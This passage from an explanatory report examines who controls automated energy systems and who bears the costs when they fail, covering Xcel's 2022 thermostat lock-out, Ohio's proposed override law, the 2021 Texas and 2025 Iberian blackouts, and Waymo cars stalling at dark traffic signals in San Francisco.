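Four actors can't show how often this happens, and because people played the devices, the resident may have argued with them more than anyone would with a real thermostat. The session is more useful for finding problems that a questionnaire would miss. A resident's long-term goal and present wish can both be sincere, and a fixed weight doesn't distinguish an exception from a change of mind. A button that allows one extra cup of coffee and restores the limit the next day would handle this case. But if every device requires such decisions, making them may take more effort than the automation saves.

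### Who in the home gets to answer

Cila and colleagues deliberately left out conflicts between residents, whose outcome depends on who has control. In *Who's In Control?* (2019), Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner interviewed 18 people in shared smart homes and questioned them during their daily lives. The person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and repairing them. Most participants had installed the devices in their homes, so the study probably understates the frustrations of other residents.

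Unequal control can be harmless when one resident enjoys the work and the others are glad to avoid it, but it can also be a means of abuse. In 2018 the *New York Times* interviewed more than 30 abuse victims, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders about the use of home devices to harass and control people. One woman described an air conditioner that switched off without her touching it.

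A controller that learns from its users can make unequal control over it permanent. Suppose the installer likes 20 °C, her partner likes 23 °C, and only she has the app. The thermostat records only her corrections, so it learns that the household prefers 20 °C. A dial on the wall would let him register his preference, but only if she couldn't reverse it from her phone a minute later. The thermostat could hold any manual change for an hour and show both residents who had changed what. That record would help a couple who disagree, but in an abusive home it would give the abuser another way to monitor the victim.

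The grid surveys have a similar problem. Only people responsible for paying the electricity bill could take part in the Texas survey, and each answered for the whole household, including any grandparent with a breathing machine or teenager studying for an exam.

### Willingness to pay and ability to pay

The main objection to prices from surveys is that households can offer only money they have. In its review of earlier studies, Brattle accepts that poorer households may give low values because they are less able to pay. The Texas study adjusted its sample so that households above and below the median income counted in the right proportions, but a poor household's low offer still lowers the average.

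In a Texas survey, households with a medical need for electricity would pay more than others to avoid short outages, but the gap disappeared as outages got longer. Long outages probably still harm people who depend on medical devices. Some of these households may have planned to go somewhere with power, while others may have reached the limit of what they could afford, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

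The price offers also made extreme needs hard to detect. The highest offer was generally no more than 50% above the amount Brattle expected for a household of that size and an outage of that length. If the expected amount was $7, someone who would have paid $300 could say yes to at most about $10.50.

Survey answers can depend on how the value of lost load is defined. Alaska Center for Energy and Power's *Value of Lost Load (VOLL)* notes that it can also mean the compensation people would accept for an outage. Income doesn't cap that amount, so this definition avoids part of the objection, but respondents can name any sum without giving anything up.

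The other part of the objection, which Brattle also acknowledges, is that people may not do what they say. Survey respondents who say yes to a $7 fee don't have to pay it, and in the Canadian trial described earlier, most people who had agreed to save electricity through an app rarely opened it.

### Testing the replies

A hypothetical shortage shows how much the method matters. An operator has to cut 1 megawatt for an hour. It can disconnect 500 richer homes that each use 2 kilowatts and would each pay $15 to avoid the outage, or 1,000 poorer homes that each use 1 kilowatt and would each pay $5. The richer households earn three times as much as the poorer ones.

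| Way of counting | Loss if richer homes lose power | Loss if poorer homes lose power | Who is disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | $7,500 | $5,000 | Poorer homes |
| $5,000 for every megawatt-hour | $5,000 | $5,000 | Tie |
| $8 for every household | $4,000 | $8,000 | Richer homes |
| Willingness to pay, weighted by income | $7,500 | $20,900 | Richer homes |

*Equal values* have a long history on the roads. The US government uses the same value for preventing a death whether the victim is rich or poor. For electricity, planners also have to decide what to make equal. A single value per megawatt-hour gives a household that uses twice as much power twice the influence, while a single value per household gives every household the same influence. Neither distinguishes a home with a breathing machine from one with a heated pool. Equal values can also hurt poorer people if they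 have to pay for the upgrades that result. A household that would rather keep $10 than have fewer outages is worse off if it is charged $10 for an upgrade that planners value at $12 on its behalf.

*Distributional weights* give more weight to a dollar when it belongs to a poorer person. The last row multiplies the poorer households' offers by 3 to the power of 1.3, or about 4.2, using an exponent from the 2022 edition of the UK Treasury's Green Book. The exact exponent hardly matters here, because any multiplier above 1.5 changes the decision. Some economists prefer to help poor people through taxes and benefits, which don't distort decisions about roads and power lines, but that works only if the government makes the transfer. A more serious weakness of weighting by income is that income doesn't reliably indicate medical need, so a rich patient who depends on a machine would count for less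 than a healthy neighbour with a lower income.

*Revealed behaviour* methods use real choices, such as buying a generator or paying a toll to save time, instead of survey answers. They deal well with the gap between what people say and what they do, but they make the income problem worse. If a family can't afford a battery, the fact that it hasn't bought one doesn't show how much it needs one, and a tenant may not be allowed to install one. Brattle also points out that in a region with few outages, backup power may cost more than it is worth to anyone.

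Citizen panels let people hear evidence and argue before they decide. In Australia, the energy regulator's *Values of customer reliability 2024* uses nearly 6,000 survey responses. Respondents first considered two local one-hour outages a year, according to the Australian Energy Council's *Can you put a price on customer reliability*. They then compared outages that differed in season, time, day, length and extent. *Submission to AER Values of Customer Reliability Methodology Draft Determination* (2024), from the consumer advocacy group PIAC, objects that such a short survey asks laypeople to judge matters too complex even for professionals. The group later called for combining surveys with deliberation.

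The network company AusNet tried something close to that. Energy Magazine's *Advancing customer outcomes* reports that it held five workshops with about 120 customers, and that a customer panel helped choose which values to measure. The panel could broaden the list of values, but the dollar figures still came from willingness to pay, measured in a later survey of 3,178 households and 349 businesses. But confident speakers can dominate a small panel, and the organisers choose the evidence it hears.

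A panel is probably better suited to setting limits and priorities than prices. Its members may struggle to say whether an hour of electricity is worth $7 or $12, but they can decide that no one's breathing machine should lose power to keep another district's air conditioning running. Surveys could then help determine how much to spend on reliability for everyone else. The operator would still need an accurate list of the homes to protect. In the Texas survey, customers reported whether an outage would endanger life, and Brattle had no way to check their answers.

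## Case reports: thermostat lock-outs, blackouts and dark traffic signals

Unlike survey respondents, who imagine losing power or comfort, the people in case reports did lose it, and the reports often identify the rule or setting responsible. One case can prove that something happens in a working system, but reporters and investigators write mostly about failures, so published cases are a poor guide to how these systems usually perform.

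### Colorado: the override that stopped working

On 30 August 2022, as temperatures around Denver rose above 90 °F (32 °C), the Comanche 3 coal-fired plant unexpectedly shut down. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest utility, responded by adjusting thermostats in AC Rewards, a voluntary demand-response programme with 22,000 customers. It also blocked customers from changing the temperature back. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that the lock lasted for hours. Tony Talarico said the thermostat at his partner's home was stuck at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C).

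Xcel had used the programme 35 times in six years and had always let households override the change, according to CPR News (2022). This time it neither warned them nor let them override it. A vice-president explained that the plant had failed too quickly for Xcel to send notices. That doesn't explain why households couldn't override the change, because a thermostat can accept a resident's correction without prior notice.

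WPXI (2022), citing the Denver television station KUSA, reports that customers in the programme could normally opt out at any time, but that rare system emergencies could trigger an event they could not override. Xcel Energy's terms for the same programme in Minnesota allow such a "mandatory event" only during a Level 2 grid alert, which means that a utility can no longer supply all the electricity it expects customers to need. The Colorado terms may have set a different trigger.

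Enrolled customers had therefore accepted that their comfort came before the utility's need to cut demand on ordinary days, but that the grid came first in an emergency. Talarico said he had no idea this could happen. CPR News pointed out that the programme's public website described it as a way to manage demand on the hottest summer days and did not mention equipment failures.

### What the lock achieved

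Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes an evaluation by the consulting firm Guidehouse that gives some idea of how customers used the override before 2022. It covers the summer of 2020, when Xcel called 15 events of four or six hours and raised thermostat settings by 4 °F. In surveys after some of these events, 20% of all respondents and 44% of those who knew an event was happening said they had opted out. If nobody opts out of an event they haven't noticed, fewer than half of the respondents knew about the event.

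Suppose each home that stays in an event saves 1 kilowatt. If 20% of 22,000 homes opted out, the rest would save 17.6 megawatts. Removing the override would add 4.4 megawatts, about 0.6% of Comanche 3's capacity of 750 megawatts. If 44% opted out, removing the override would add 9.7 megawatts, or 1.3%.

These savings are small compared with the plant's output, but they could power a neighbourhood. If Xcel had needed another 4.4 megawatts and had cut off homes using 2 kilowatts each, 2,200 homes would have lost all power. Locking the thermostats of 4,400 households that wanted to opt out would arguably have been less harmful. That argument depends on how close Xcel was to cutting customers off, which its explanations in the two news reports don't include.

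Customers received $100 for enrolling and $25 a year afterwards. The 2020 events lasted 60 to 90 hours in total, so the annual payment came to roughly 28 to 42 cents an hour. Many people seemed content with this, as 90% of customers in the evaluation said they were likely to stay and about 4% a year left. Some of the reported discomfort may have had other causes, because nearly half of the people who answered a "placebo" survey, sent when there had been no event, also said their home's comfort had changed.

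Those results come from a summer in which everyone could opt out, so they don't show how many customers would have accepted the same payment for a programme that could lock them out of their thermostats.

### A setting is not a temperature

Some Xcel customers said on social media that their homes reached 88 °F (31 °C) during the lock-out. Nobody appears to have checked these reports, but they are compatible with a thermostat locked at 79 °F. Some rooms can become much warmer than the setting if the air conditioner is weak, or if the upstairs is hotter than the hall where the thermostat hangs.

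A limit on how far the utility may change the thermostat setting therefore doesn't prevent dangerous room temperatures. Guidehouse had recommended that Xcel compare settings with actual indoor temperatures during events and consider a temperature threshold. In April 2022, less than five months before the lock-out, Xcel announced that it would analyse both and improve its communication about events.

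A temperature threshold could also resolve part of the dispute about consent. Xcel's vice-president for customer solutions stressed that people had chosen the programme for its payments. But the person who enrols consents on behalf of everyone at home, including infants, guests and people who are ill. A lock that released whenever the room reached, say, 82 °F would protect them even if the account holder was out. If 5% of the 22,000 homes reached that temperature, the programme would save about 1.1 megawatts less.

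Utilities have a reason to resist wider exceptions, because a programme that lets everyone opt out may shrink in the hottest weather, when the grid needs it most. In a South Dakota regulatory filing, Xcel Energy had to explain why it should pay customers who could opt out of events. It replied that it tracked opt-outs and could remove customers who abused them or change their terms. This policy favours customers who rarely feel the heat over those who feel it badly, unless the utility allows for medical needs.

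### What the screen tells people

In a video that circulated in August 2026, a Colorado woman said her thermostat would not go below 79 °F because the regional grid was under stress. She wanted households with infants or elderly people to have an easier way to opt out. Daily Dot reported her account but could not verify it. Some commenters replied that she had taken the money and agreed to the terms.

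The reports differ on the programme's details. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) attributes the block to AC Rewards. Daily Dot does not name the programme and reports sign-up credits of about $50 to $150, whereas AC Rewards paid $100 in Colorado. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, lists AC Rewards and Saver's Switch as separate Xcel programmes. The Minnesota terms describe Saver's Switch as a device on the air-conditioning unit, so a thermostat message fits AC Rewards better.

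If it was AC Rewards, the message contradicted the programme's advertising. The enrolment page for Xcel Energy customers in August 2026 said that they could "opt out of any event, any time". On a 2024 page, Google told owners of its Nest thermostats that Xcel might call "critical" events when the grid needed them, but also that they could stop participating at any time by changing the temperature. Someone who read either page could reasonably expect the override to work in an emergency.

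A misleading message can discourage people from using a working override. In Wisconsin, the utility We Energies says customers can override its thermostat events without losing any reward. TMJ4's *Customers weigh comfort against savings in We Energies Smart Thermostat program* describes a customer, Rosana Hernandez, whose thermostat displayed a warning during a heatwave in July 2026 that she might lose rewards if she changed the setting. She left it alone, and about 20 minutes later the thermostat showed 83 °F (28 °C).

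The programme limits each adjustment to 4 °F and four hours. Hernandez normally kept her home at 75 °F, so the limit would have allowed a setting of at most 79 °F, but she saw 83 °F. If a utility counted her as choosing not to override, its data would reflect her fear of losing money as well as her comfort.

### Ohio's guaranteed override

Ohio legislators have proposed putting the override into law. House Bill 427, introduced in August 2025, would let utilities raise the temperature setting on a customer's air conditioner, lower it on a water heater or cycle other appliances at peak times. *H.B. 427 Bill Analysis* (Fleeson, 2025) explains that a customer could override any individual event, but the utility could set rules restricting how customers who did so could participate in future.

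The bill would prevent a repeat of the 2022 lock-out but would still allow a utility to exclude people who often need the override. For example, a parent who used it to cool the house for a sick baby could lose next summer's payment. For ordinary events, this is much like Xcel's arrangement in Minnesota. The main difference is that an Ohio customer would keep the override in emergencies.

The conflict remains despite that guarantee. If too many people override and the operator still lacks power, it may resort to a rolling blackout, which nobody can override. The blackout then harms whole streets instead of the people who accepted payment to reduce their use. Whether that is fairer depends partly on how well those people understood the offer.

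Ohio already has a smaller working example, run by the utility AEP Ohio with over 19,000 customers, according to the environmental group OEC Action Fund (2025). AEP may adjust thermostats by no more than 3 degrees, and customers can override the change at any time. Ten events in the summer of 2025 each saved around 15 megawatts, or about 0.8 kilowatts per enrolled home. A programme can therefore deliver useful savings while letting customers override it at any time, although these events don't show how it would perform in a grid emergency.

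The bill also raises a conflict between customers who take part and those who don't. In *Testimony on House Bill 427*, O'Brien (2025), speaking for the state office that represents residential utility customers, warned that if a programme cost more than it earned, utilities could recover the difference through everyone's rates. Her office wanted utilities to cover all costs with revenue from the capacity market, which pays power plants and demand-response programmes to be available when needed. There is a case for sharing some costs, because a more reliable grid benefits everyone, but a household without air conditioning would then help pay its neighbours to use theirs less.

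As of June 2026, the bill was still in the House Energy Committee, according to Ohio House's *House Bill 427*.

Utilities can also ask people to use less power without controlling their equipment. On hot days, Xcel's Colorado customers now receive messages asking them to cut back from 4 to 8 p.m., when electricity costs more. Denver7's *Xcel Energy asks customers in Colorado to cut back power use* quotes a consumer advocate who calls these messages requests, not demands. Customers keep control of their thermostats, but one pointed out that people who work from nine to five have to cook and do laundry during those hours. Cutting back is less voluntary for a household that can't move its chores or can't afford the higher price.

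### Texas: saving the grid in February 2021

O'Connor explains that rolling blackouts are supposed to be short and to rotate between areas. In Texas in February 2021, many were long and did not rotate. Extreme cold had disabled power plants while demand for heating rose sharply, according to a joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and NERC, the body that writes North America's reliability standards.

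Texas's grid normally runs at 60 hertz. Early on 15 February, so many power plants failed that the frequency began to fall, and at 1:20 a.m. ERCOT ordered utilities to disconnect customers using 1,000 megawatts. More plants failed, and by shortly after 2 a.m. ERCOT had raised the total to 10,500 megawatts.

In between, frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, protective equipment could have started disconnecting another 17,000 megawatts of generation, which would probably have blacked out the whole grid. The lowest reading was 59.302 hertz, just above the 59.3 hertz at which automatic relays would have started disconnecting customers.

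Supplying customers in the moment conflicted with keeping the grid able to supply anyone. A complete collapse might have taken days or weeks to reverse, because most power plants need electricity from the grid to start. By that point, it was hard to avoid cutting off some customers. The choice of which customers to cut off came next and depended on lists that utilities had written earlier.

### Why the cuts did not rotate

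At the worst point, ERCOT had ordered 20,000 megawatts of cuts, about 26% of the peak demand it would otherwise have expected. It divided the cuts among local utilities, which chose the circuits to disconnect. A circuit supplies a group of neighbouring customers, so a utility usually couldn't cut power to homes while keeping it on for a hospital on the same circuit.

Utilities did not disconnect circuits that served hospitals and other critical customers. They also had to keep about 25% of demand connected on circuits with automatic relays, which would cut power if the frequency fell further. If a utility had already disconnected those circuits by hand, the relays would have had nothing to cut.

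Suppose a utility has 100 megawatts of demand. It sets aside 25 for the relays and 35 for critical circuits, which leaves 40 for rotating outages. If it has to cut 26, each remaining circuit must be off for 26/40, or 65%, of the time, so people there would have power for about eight hours a day. If critical circuits make up 50 megawatts, only 25 remain, and the utility can't reach its target even if it keeps all the remaining circuits off continuously.

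The inquiry found that utilities had too few circuits to rotate such large cuts. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. The state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, many from hypothermia. That count includes deaths the outages did not cause, such as those in road accidents.

The rule protected critical services, but it also kept the power on for anyone who happened to share their circuit. A healthy person near a hospital might keep the heating on while someone across town who relied on a breathing machine lost power. More switches on each circuit would let utilities disconnect smaller groups and rotate the cuts among more customers. A register of people with medical needs would help only if the utility could keep their circuits on or bring them batteries.

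### Cutting the power plants' own fuel supply

Some of the disconnected customers were helping to produce electricity. Gas-fired power plants need gas from wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors, which can need grid power themselves. Most gas production and processing facilities were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers. Some had signed up for demand response, a program in which the grid operator paid them to reduce consumption in an emergency.

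This created the same kind of loop as the heater and the window in a smart home, but with much greater consequences. Suppose every 100 megawatts of disconnected customers includes gas facilities that fuel 20 megawatts of generation. The operator then has to cut another 20 megawatts, which removes 4 more megawatts of generation, and so on:

100 + 20 + 4 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.2) = 125 megawatts

If the proportion were 50%, the total would be 200. Utilities could break the loop by exempting the gas facilities, but only if they knew where the facilities were.

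The disconnections caused less than half of the gas shortage. The inquiry attributed about 43% of the fall in gas production to freezing and other weather problems at the facilities, and about 21% to loss of power, which included storm damage to power lines as well as deliberate cuts. Freezing also disabled many power plants directly, so a perfect list of critical customers would have reduced the power shortage but not ended it.

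Texas lawmakers responded in 2021 by requiring regulators to identify critical gas facilities and to set standards for preparing power plants for cold weather. Identifying the gas facilities changed the order in which customers are disconnected, and the standards should make disconnections less likely.

### Which neighbourhoods went dark

Researchers disagree about how race and income affected who lost power. In *Frozen Out in Texas* (2021), Carvallo, Hsu and colleagues compared satellite images of night-time lights before and during the blackouts. They estimated that areas with a high share of minority residents were over four times as likely to lose power as predominantly white areas, whatever their income. Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022) used mobile-phone activity and other data from Harris County, which includes Houston, and found more extensive and longer outages among both minority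 and low-income groups.

The studies' findings on income may differ because they cover different places, but the studies also measure outages indirectly. In satellite images, a home without power looks the same as one where residents have switched off the lights to save electricity, as officials had asked. Phone activity can fall because people have left a neighbourhood to stay with relatives. Matching utility records of when each circuit was off to census data would show more directly whether outages varied with income.

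Both findings could arise even if nobody chose circuits by race. If hospitals and other protected sites are more common in some districts, sparing their circuits will spread the outages unequally. A utility can check for such a pattern before the next emergency by comparing its circuit lists with a map of the population.

Texas has since changed which customers it can cut. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, mainly covers new electricity users that need at least 75 megawatts, such as large data centres. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility curtail them during load shedding. As an emergency approaches, ERCOT can also have some large users switch to backup generators or reduce consumption, potentially before any household loses power.

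Disconnecting a 300-megawatt data centre could keep 150,000 homes running at 2 kilowatts each. Many data centres have backup generators, which few homes have. But a data centre might process hospital records or emergency calls, so the harm from cutting its power can't be judged by its size alone.

### Spain and Portugal: too much voltage

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in mainland Spain and Portugal began when voltage rose out of control, even though both grids had enough generation that morning. They collapsed at about 12:33 p.m. Spanish time. In its final report, published in March 2026, the European expert panel that investigated the blackout blamed a combination of causes, including weak voltage control, power plants disconnecting and swings in the flow of power across the grid.

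Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying it raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants exchanged reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. If such a plant absorbs 20 units while producing 100 megawatts, reducing its output to 60 megawatts cuts the absorption to 12 units, which raises the voltage even if it is already too high.

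In the half hour before the collapse, operators twice damped swings in power and voltage by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines, but these steps also raised the voltage. Plants then began to disconnect to protect their equipment. They had been absorbing reactive power, so their loss raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect.

Each disconnection acted as an interlock, protecting one piece of equipment, but many disconnections within seconds brought the grid down. Spain's government concluded that some plants had disconnected at voltages they were supposed to withstand. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of Europe. That limit was only 5 kilovolts below the level at which plants could disconnect.

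Once frequency fell, automatic load shedding disconnected customers, as it would have done in Texas. Load shedding is the standard remedy for a shortage of generation, but it also tends to raise voltage, because lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power. It therefore aggravated the other problem, which was high voltage. Power returned to most of Portugal by around midnight and to nearly all of Spain by the following morning.

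Afterwards, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, began keeping more gas-fired plants running to control voltage. These plants displace cheaper solar and wind power, so the operator accepted higher emissions and higher costs for customers in return for a more secure grid.

If five extra plants each ran at 200 megawatts all year, and their electricity cost €90 more per megawatt-hour than the power they replaced, the extra cost would be about €790 million a year. Spain's main employers' federation estimated that the blackout cost the economy €1.6 billion, so the plants would pay for themselves only if they prevented a blackout like this about every two years. The calculation omits deaths and the risk of something worse, and the operator might need the plants for only part of the year.

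In June 2025, Spain's regulator approved rules that let wind and solar plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage and be paid for it. These plants are the cheapest to run, but before the change they could not provide all the voltage support their equipment was capable of. If enough of them take part and respond reliably, Red Eléctrica can run fewer gas plants to control voltage, which may provide the same security at lower cost.

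### San Francisco: cautious cars at dark junctions

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 PG&E customers in San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark across much of the city. California drivers must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, stopping and then taking turns.

Waymo's driverless taxis followed the same rule, but some stopped for long periods and blocked the road. Waymo said that its cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests surged and replies were delayed. The company suspended its service that evening.

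Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and cars send 60 a minute during the outage. After ten minutes, 400 requests are waiting, and a car that joins then will wait 20 minutes. A check that adds a few seconds on an ordinary day can therefore block a junction when hundreds of cars need the check at once.

For one car, waiting for confirmation reasonably puts safety ahead of speed. But the company's passengers get much of that safety, while the drivers, bus passengers and ambulance crews behind the car bear much of the delay. A stopped car can also create danger if other drivers swerve around it. Testing each car alone would miss this problem, because it appears only when many cars stop at once.

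PG&E managed the electricity, the city managed the signals and Waymo managed its cars, so no single controller was responsible for the balance. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests for human checks, but it also means accepting some crossings that a person would previously have checked.

The city could reduce the problem by fitting signals with batteries, which would keep them working for a few hours and also help human drivers and pedestrians. PG&E could make its substations more reliable. Each of the three would pay for its own improvement, but much of the benefit would go to people who aren't its customers, so each has a reason to wait for the others.
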